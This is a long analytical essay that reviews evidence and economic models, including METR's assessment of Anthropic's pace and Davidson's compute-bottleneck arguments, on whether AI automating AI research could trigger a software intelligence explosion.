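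Two broader measures of ability do not bend when OpenAI's loss does. METR compared the losses with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and with an index of its own. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason. A model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. Both indices let models use tokens freely, and how much each ability contributes to the performance of OpenAI's models has varied over time. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

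Some capability gains before 2026 came without a lower loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the base models of GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason. For open-weight reasoning models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that ECI scores at a fixed loss rise 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress in these models doesn't show up in loss.

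OpenAI's progress may therefore have come mostly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026. Its overall pace may have changed much less than the loss curve suggests. The bend is good evidence that a lab can improve its base models very quickly, but weak evidence that AI as a whole sped up sevenfold.

### Discoveries, small steps and scale

Reasoning is probably the best recent case of one idea changing the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of ability. On three of them, a separate line for reasoning models fit best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. An early estimate found that the initial jump on some benchmarks matched the gain from about ten times more training compute, which by Epoch AI's best guess is one year of progress, though the models needed far more compute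 to answer each question. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Different labs seem to have got this benefit at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that neither has sped up twice. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic and said AI assistance probably drove much of it, though METR had no decisive evidence. If nostalgebraist is right, the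 apparent continuing acceleration across the industry is partly one discovery spreading from lab to lab.

Small steps can also add up quickly, at least in small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest possible time, entrants cut the record by 20% in three months, to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the many changes that produced this gain. The change it ranks as most widely useful accounted for only about three of the roughly 35 seconds saved. If training time kept falling by 20% every three months, training would become about 2.4 times as fast each year without any breakthrough. But according to the post, not every change will work at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues' tests suggest that such gains overlap.

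On the evidence so far, a few discoveries account for most of the gain from better algorithms, and the largest became more valuable as training runs grew. Years of work on data also added a lot. Minor changes to model design improved efficiency least, though some made the large runs possible.

The Transformer shows how large a gain a single discovery can bring. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, again by extrapolation, that its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, the year it appeared. That equals nearly two years of progress at a rate of tenfold a year, on a scale of computing that was already in use. Developers still needed years to build on the Transformer, but much of that delay was human research time. A second discovery of that size could therefore bring a sudden jump on existing chips. The jump would still be far short of a thousandfold, and nothing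 in the record shows a thousandfold gain arriving within months.

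## Whether AI that improves AI software would keep accelerating

Until recently, people did nearly all of the research that improved AI software. If AI did it instead, each improvement would also strengthen the research workforce, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. A software intelligence explosion is progress that accelerates because of this loop, with the stock of chips held fixed. Developers would keep buying chips in practice, but assuming a fixed stock shows whether the loop could sustain itself without new ones.

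Fully automating AI research would make progress faster but wouldn't necessarily make it accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI alone can keep speeding up, without growth in human labour or training compute. A developer that replaced all its researchers with AI might see one large jump in speed and then a gradual slowdown if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI workforce grew.

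### The threshold for acceleration

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

growth rate of S = a × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here *S* is the level of the software, *E* is the research effort and *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. It is normally lower because people or AIs working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

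If doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while ideas becoming harder to find multiplies it by 2^(−β). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ/β, the returns to software research, is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

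If λ is 0.6, doubling effort makes research about 1.52 times as fast. If β is 0.5, the scarcity of ideas cuts that pace by 29%, which leaves a small gain in speed, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.75, the cut is 41%, and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long. The returns (λ/β) are 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one.

These differences take a while to matter. If the first doubling took three months, a thousandfold gain would take 30 months at a steady pace, 22 months with returns of 1.2, and 50 months with returns of 0.8.

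### Estimating the returns

The equation can also be used to estimate the returns from the past, when people did the research and the number of researchers didn't depend on software quality. If software improved at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software efficiency doubled every six months while research effort doubled every year, the returns would be 2. If effort instead doubled every four months, they would be only 0.67.

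Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this kind of comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They began with two figures for language models. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval 5 to 14 months), and the number of tokens a dollar could buy from models of equal ability had doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021. The training figure leaves out improvements in post-training, while the price figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so they settled on a doubling time of about six months. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which had probably grown more slowly than software had improved. That puts the returns above 1.

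Progress in other areas varied widely. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every four months in the game of Go. Close to half of the families of computer algorithms studied had hardly improved in decades, at least on very large problems. If AI research moved to a new kind of system, its past rate of progress might therefore be a poor guide to its future rate.

The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort. Their supply of chips for experiments was growing too, so some improvements attributed to having more researchers may have needed more compute. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace grew with the size of training runs, and it is unclear how many similar gains researchers could find if the runs stopped growing.

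Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to allow for some of this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by adjusting the estimates for the limited supply of compute and for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous. This gave returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They concluded that progress had about a 60% chance of accelerating, at least at first.

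### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen if a developer could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They held compute fixed and assumed that the developer would not pause for safety checks or wait for people to understand the results.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. For four months instead of one year, the chances are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from better software and additional compute together. They attribute half of this progress to each, so software alone would have to advance by six years at its usual pace to produce three years of overall progress.

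For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Six years of progress would amount to a millionfold rise in effective compute. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that this might take a developer from 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

The result depends mainly on the returns, the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. For the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much faster AI progress as a whole would go, the researchers answered 2 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. When they estimated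 each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the average rose to 14. Guesses from five people are weak evidence, especially since the average nearly tripled when the question was asked differently.

The initial speed-up matters a great deal, because it can produce a fast takeoff even if the returns are below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. With λ at 0.6 and no upper limit on software, the equation then gives these times:

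| Returns to software research | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.0 | 3.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.8 | 6.3 months | 24 months |

With returns of 0.8, progress slows from the start but still produces a thousandfold gain in about half a year. Whether returns are above or below 1 matters more for progress after that.

The limit on software is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning, and guess that further gains are possible beyond that, for a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. In their simulation, the returns fall by a fixed amount with each doubling and reach zero at the limit. If the returns start at 1.2 and the limit is ten factors of ten away, or about 33 doublings, they drop below 1 after five or six doublings, so progress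 accelerates only until software is roughly 50 times as good. Software then keeps improving for a long time, but ever more slowly. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the returns may fall differently.

### Objections to the forecast

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would go beyond about a tenfold improvement, which Davidson and Houlden equate to only about a year of ordinary progress. The main reason for doubt is that experiments need chips as well as ideas, and it is unclear from the data how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got divergent answers from two versions of the same model.

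Three-month training runs could also slow the loop, however fast the research went. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten the runs. A method ten times as efficient could train an equally good model in about nine days. This works, but a developer who uses an efficiency gain to save time can't also use it to train a better model. When Davidson and Houlden put some of the progress in their simulation into faster training, their broad conclusion stayed the same.

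A harder objection to answer is that the simulation extends past trends without describing any actual improvement. It doesn't model whether the gains would come from synthetic data, new designs or something else, so it can't show whether one source would run out. Davidson and Houlden list this among the limitations. They also warn that AI might discover an entirely new approach, or that the current one might stop working soon after AI took over the research. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

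### Anthropic's pace in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research to have a detectable effect on a developer's rate of progress. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

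METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
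| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

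METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

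Outsiders can't check much of this. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's analysis of bottlenecks is also missing. These two findings bear most directly on whether the loop will continue. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but outsiders largely have to take METR's word that AI caused it.

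### Reinforcement learning as another explanation

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Nobody attributed that change to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later one should need a different explanation.

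This fits the timing well, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed at the start. But reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kaplan points out that it has no effect on pretraining loss, yet Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026. Something else must have improved too, though that doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

The release of unusually large models could also have made progress look like a steady speed-up. The data on public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise at a constant pace. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models in METR's data rule this out and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's graph using Claude Opus 5.5 and found that the data fit a jump with Mythos followed by progress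 1.63 times as fast as before (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Some of the internal models also appear to be versions of public ones, so the graph contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

One year of noisy scores is too little to separate these explanations, but more time should help. A one-time benefit from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic progressing faster but at a steady rate, as seems to have happened at OpenAI after 2024. If AI research is driving a loop with returns above 1, progress should keep accelerating.

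### How much faster the researchers must be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the removed evidence.

Overall progress comes from software and training compute, and only software sped up. For the overall pace to double, software must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep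 growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that, after several months of this, Anthropic's researchers are working as if they had about ten days for every day that passes.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure of ten. But Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate, so her figure doesn't confirm that the pace doubled, and the staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

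In July, METR (2026) calculated a lower figure, starting from a report that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one standard formula gives a total gain in output of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Several other formulas also gave more than double. All these estimates assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. They count only the help with coding, so the true gain could be larger.

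Anthropic's own data on automation are hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Even if the 26% of research and development that AI was completing with little supervision in August took people no time, AI would also need to have cut the time people spent on everything else to about a seventh. This is possible, since an agent under close supervision can still do most of a task, but it would be a very large reduction.

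The size of the speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast with AI but overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given under a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

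### What the speed-up implies about the loop

A faster pace brings full automation closer, but it doesn't establish that progress would accelerate afterwards. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* on 12 November that METR's findings had strongly shortened his estimate of the time to full automation but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

He divides the loop into stages. In the first, more capable models supply more research labour. A moderate rise in capability had recently produced a large rise in labour, so this effect is much stronger than he had thought.

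The extra labour also has to increase total research effort even though compute isn't growing any faster. Some economists had argued that progress is limited by the scarcer input. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules out the strongest version of that view, because labour sped up while compute growth didn't. A shortage of compute could still slow progress later, which he had always found more plausible.

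Finally, the additional effort has to produce more capable models. Davidson raised his estimate of this link only a little. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without more effort. He argues that people who doubt AI's role in the speed-up should raise their estimate of this link more than he did, because something else must then explain the faster progress. His argument seems right about the past, but a future loop would benefit only if researchers keep finding methods as productive as reinforcement learning.

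Davidson concludes that the loop "could go either way". Even if it doesn't accelerate, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. The faster pace would last, but by itself it would bring only two or three years' worth of progress in a year.

Lifland and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. They now expect that some time in 2027 a developer would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. One of their methods assumes that Anthropic's recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it predicts such AI researchers by the end of 2027. Another keeps only the runs of their older model that match METR's estimate, which gives a median date of February 2027.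 The second method deserves less weight because the older model assigned such a low probability to METR's finding that something may be wrong with it, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine what.

### Engineering and invention

The equation assumes that research effort rises in step with software, which requires AI to do every part of research. AI may be much better at engineering than at invention. Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that the findings may not carry over to more complex work. Research taste, the ability to pick ideas that turn out to be worth trying, is hard to check. Davidson and Houlden cite forecasts from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, that an AI as good as the best human coders but with weaker taste would speed up progress by a factor of 5, and a superhuman AI researcher by a factor of 417.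 The filtered model that Lifland and colleagues used implies that by September 2026 AI had about the taste of a median researcher, but they inferred this from METR's estimate rather than measuring it.

Invention matters because a few discoveries have produced most of the past gains from better algorithms. If people still have to make the discoveries, AI can test and apply each one faster, but the supply of new ones will limit how fast AI software improves. Progress at Anthropic could still have doubled without AI inventing anything important, if enough of the work is coding, running experiments and fixing problems.

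AI is improving quickly at that kind of work. Eth and Davidson noted that in early 2025, AI could already beat experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, while people did better when they had more time. METR has since reported that models are rapidly gaining the skills needed for AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. For example, METR's older time-horizon tasks had mostly become too easy by the time *My picture of the present in AI* was written. Invention would be even harder to test, because even experts often can't tell whether an idea is good until someone has tried it at scale.

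## Whether research stalls without more computing power

Testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model with it, which takes chips. A software intelligence explosion would add many researchers but no chips, so they could have far more ideas than they could test. Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to such an explosion in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), although he is mostly unconvinced by it.

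The objection is that with a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow down no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. Nobody can work out by theory alone which methods will succeed, so researchers have to run experiments. They could plan these better and waste less compute, but only until no waste was left. Improvements also get harder to find, so each one would take more experiments than the last.

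### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a company wants to produce the same research at the lowest cost. The elasticity is the percentage by which the company would raise its compute per researcher. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits how much research gets done.

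The standard formula assumes that the elasticity is the same for every mix of inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour and *α* is the weight on compute. The exponent *ρ* (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity, so *ρ* is negative when compute and labour are complements.

Set today's compute, labour and output at 1, and give the inputs equal weights. If labour grows without limit and *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks to nothing, which leaves an output of 0.5^(1/ρ). With *ρ* at −0.2 that is 2 to the fifth power, or 32. With *ρ* at −0.5 it is only 4. The formula gives these outputs when compute stays fixed:

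| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson treats *Y* as the pace of software progress, so the last column shows the limit on that pace. The limit rules out endless acceleration, but not necessarily a fast takeoff. Suppose that software now doubles every three months and that *β*, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, is 0.5. With unlimited labour and a ceiling of 32, the first doubling would take about three days and a thousandfold gain about seven months. With a ceiling of 4, the same gain would take nearly five years. In both cases progress would slow from the start, because research effort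 could rise no further.

The height of the ceiling therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to estimate from the 2026 evidence. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2, since software must have sped up by more than progress as a whole. But if AI has multiplied research labour about tenfold, as Cotra estimates, most values of *ρ* in the table give much the same speed-up. The speed-ups would differ substantially only with far more labour than anyone has yet applied.

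Sceptics have had to borrow a value from elsewhere. Researchers at Epoch AI cited one study's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

### What AI companies' spending shows

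Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies instead. In their model, when the elasticity is above 1, compute for experiments never becomes a hard limit, and progress accelerates if the returns to software research are greater than 1. When it is below 1, acceleration lasts only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an intelligence explosion.

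Their method relies on prices. A company that keeps its costs down will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, staff or compute, and the size of the shift shows how well one can replace the other. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and how much of it was used in research.

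When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in plain operations, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour an excellent substitute for compute. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

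The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same spending. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If labour and compute were complements, labour's share should have grown instead, because labour was becoming relatively scarce. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If researchers need experiments of that size, the growing share spent on compute suggests that companies couldn't replace those experiments with labour.

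There are reasons to doubt both versions. If plain operations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the elasticity, but it changed it completely. The version with frontier experiments relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the inputs whose effect they were trying to measure.

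The ratio may be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "training". The other data are rough too, because the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

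Whitfill and Wu seem too generous in saying that their results hold up qualitatively when they vary the method. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but within the margin of error. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would cap progress at about 300 times the current pace, which is high enough to permit a very fast takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

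Even with an elasticity of exactly 1, which puts no ceiling on progress, progress might not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that leading AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, a 1% rise in labour alone raises research effort by a third of a percent, so the returns to software research must be divided by three. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give returns of about 0.95 before this correction and 0.3 after it. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, instead of threefold, the corrected figure would still be only about 0.7.

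Davidson and Houlden's higher median of 1.2 also counts gains in the AI researchers' abilities. Ho and Whitfill leave those gains out of their calculation and acknowledge that nobody knows whether a researcher twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones or many more.

Chips also have to run the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this limit separately, leaving out the compute needed for experiments and training. In the model, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and also produce more research per chip on the tasks it already does. If only the share grows, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and if only output per chip grows, the tasks left to people limit progress. An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both, and recent trends suggest returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for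 output per chip. An explosion occurred in 49% of the paper's simulations.

So the odds are about even, and would be lower if we included the computing power needed for experiments. Running AI and running experiments already compete for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

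### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson thinks economists' estimates of how easily labour can replace capital are weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also cover only a year or so. Over longer periods, labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily, perhaps because companies invent ways of working that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks rather than decades.

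Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a company would make progress if its research staff were all as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This is only a guess from a small group, but it suggests that the quality of labour could matter a lot even with the same chips.

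Davidson also argues that a ceiling of 6 is too low to believe. Very capable AIs could test ideas in smaller models, stop failing experiments early, design more informative ones and speed up all the code that the chips run. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent to most of these methods. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This reasoning is partly circular, since the two sides disagree about the ceiling itself, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low one.

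Davidson gives the most weight to the possibility of improving AI without experiments that need a lot of compute. With a negative *ρ*, the formula assumes that a shortage of compute holds back all progress. But he thinks there are several routes to much better AI, and only one of them has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or use those models to produce better training data. A shortage of chips would prevent an explosion only if it blocked every route, though the routes that need few chips may offer smaller gains.

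The formula also fits the history of AI badly if *ρ* is strongly negative. Since 2012 the compute available for AI experiments has grown very roughly a hundred-millionfold, while research labour has grown perhaps a few thousandfold. With *ρ* at −0.4, the growing scarcity of labour relative to compute should have reduced the ratio of spending on compute to spending on labour about sixtyfold, but most of the money still goes to compute. Davidson later said that this argument had moved him further towards values above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, because that number has changed far less.

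It therefore matters whether experiments can use less compute. When a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. If better software increases the number of experiments as fast as it adds AI labour, both inputs to research double together. In the standard formula, this doubles output whatever the elasticity, so the outcome again depends on whether the returns to software research are above 1.

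The sceptic can reply that the experiments have to keep up with the frontier. A better algorithm makes the largest training run and the experiments more powerful by the same factor, so the chips can support only as many frontier-sized experiments as before. But instead of continuing to push the frontier, a developer could study models of a fixed ability with less and less computing power, at least for a while, and use what it learned in one large run later.

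Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that research doesn't need a constant number of such experiments, though individual companies may have kept running as many as before.

In April 2025 Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defined such an explosion as at least a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware. He called the numbers very tentative and conceded that his report with Eth had probably been a little too optimistic in setting *ρ* at 0. He argues that the difference between 0 and −0.2 hardly matters while AI multiplies research labour up to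 a thousandfold, but matters a great deal beyond about a hundred-thousandfold. On this view, an explosion could start despite a shortage of chips, but the shortage would eventually stop it.

### Methods that need large training runs

In the formula, chips matter only for finding better algorithms, but some algorithms also need large training runs to be worth much. If the most valuable ones do, a fixed stock of chips limits both the chance of discovering them and the benefit of having them.

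Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the biggest algorithmic advances have depended on compute. He and his colleagues sorted past improvements by whether they help at any scale or only in large models, then tested several on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Together, three improvements that help at any scale cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training the small model but became important in much larger ones.

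Josephson contrasts that 3.5-fold gain with the Transformer, which he credits with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. He estimates that advances like the Transformer account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from algorithms. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips, yet it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In Josephson's view, the methods that helped DeepSeek most also work best at scale.

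This classification doesn't separate whether a method gains value with scale from whether a small test can reveal that value, and the two affect a takeoff differently. The Transformer already clearly beat the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison, so researchers with few chips could have spotted its advantage, even though they couldn't have got its full benefit. Multi-query attention, by contrast, would have looked useless to them. Josephson's team tested its algorithms at a single size and relied on published work for the rest, so the evidence that major discoveries require large experiments is weaker than the evidence that they help most in large runs.

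Past progress in algorithms may have depended heavily on growing computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all the gain at that fixed size comes from the switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be much longer.

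These results don't cover everything that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. But nobody has measured how the benefit of this training grows with compute. Better data may depend on scale much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that AI might sustain an intelligence explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and automatic graders that a model practises with.

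If much of the past progress came from growing training runs rather than research, the usual estimates of the returns to software research are too high. Epoch AI points out that hardly any forecasts allow for this. Without larger training runs, researchers could still make progress by finding one method with a huge advantage at today's scale, or a great many with small advantages that add up. Epoch AI's reviewer, Anson Ho, thinks both are probably hard, since otherwise someone would have found such methods already. His argument is reasonable for human researchers but weaker for millions of AI researchers who can try ideas that nobody has had time for.

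Scale-dependence can also make an explosion more likely. Forethought describes a separate pool of possible algorithms at each scale of compute, which researchers can explore only once training runs get that large. They have explored the small-scale pools for years but have only begun to explore the largest-scale ones. A method that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if discovered later on much larger machines, and it would also be easier to notice. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

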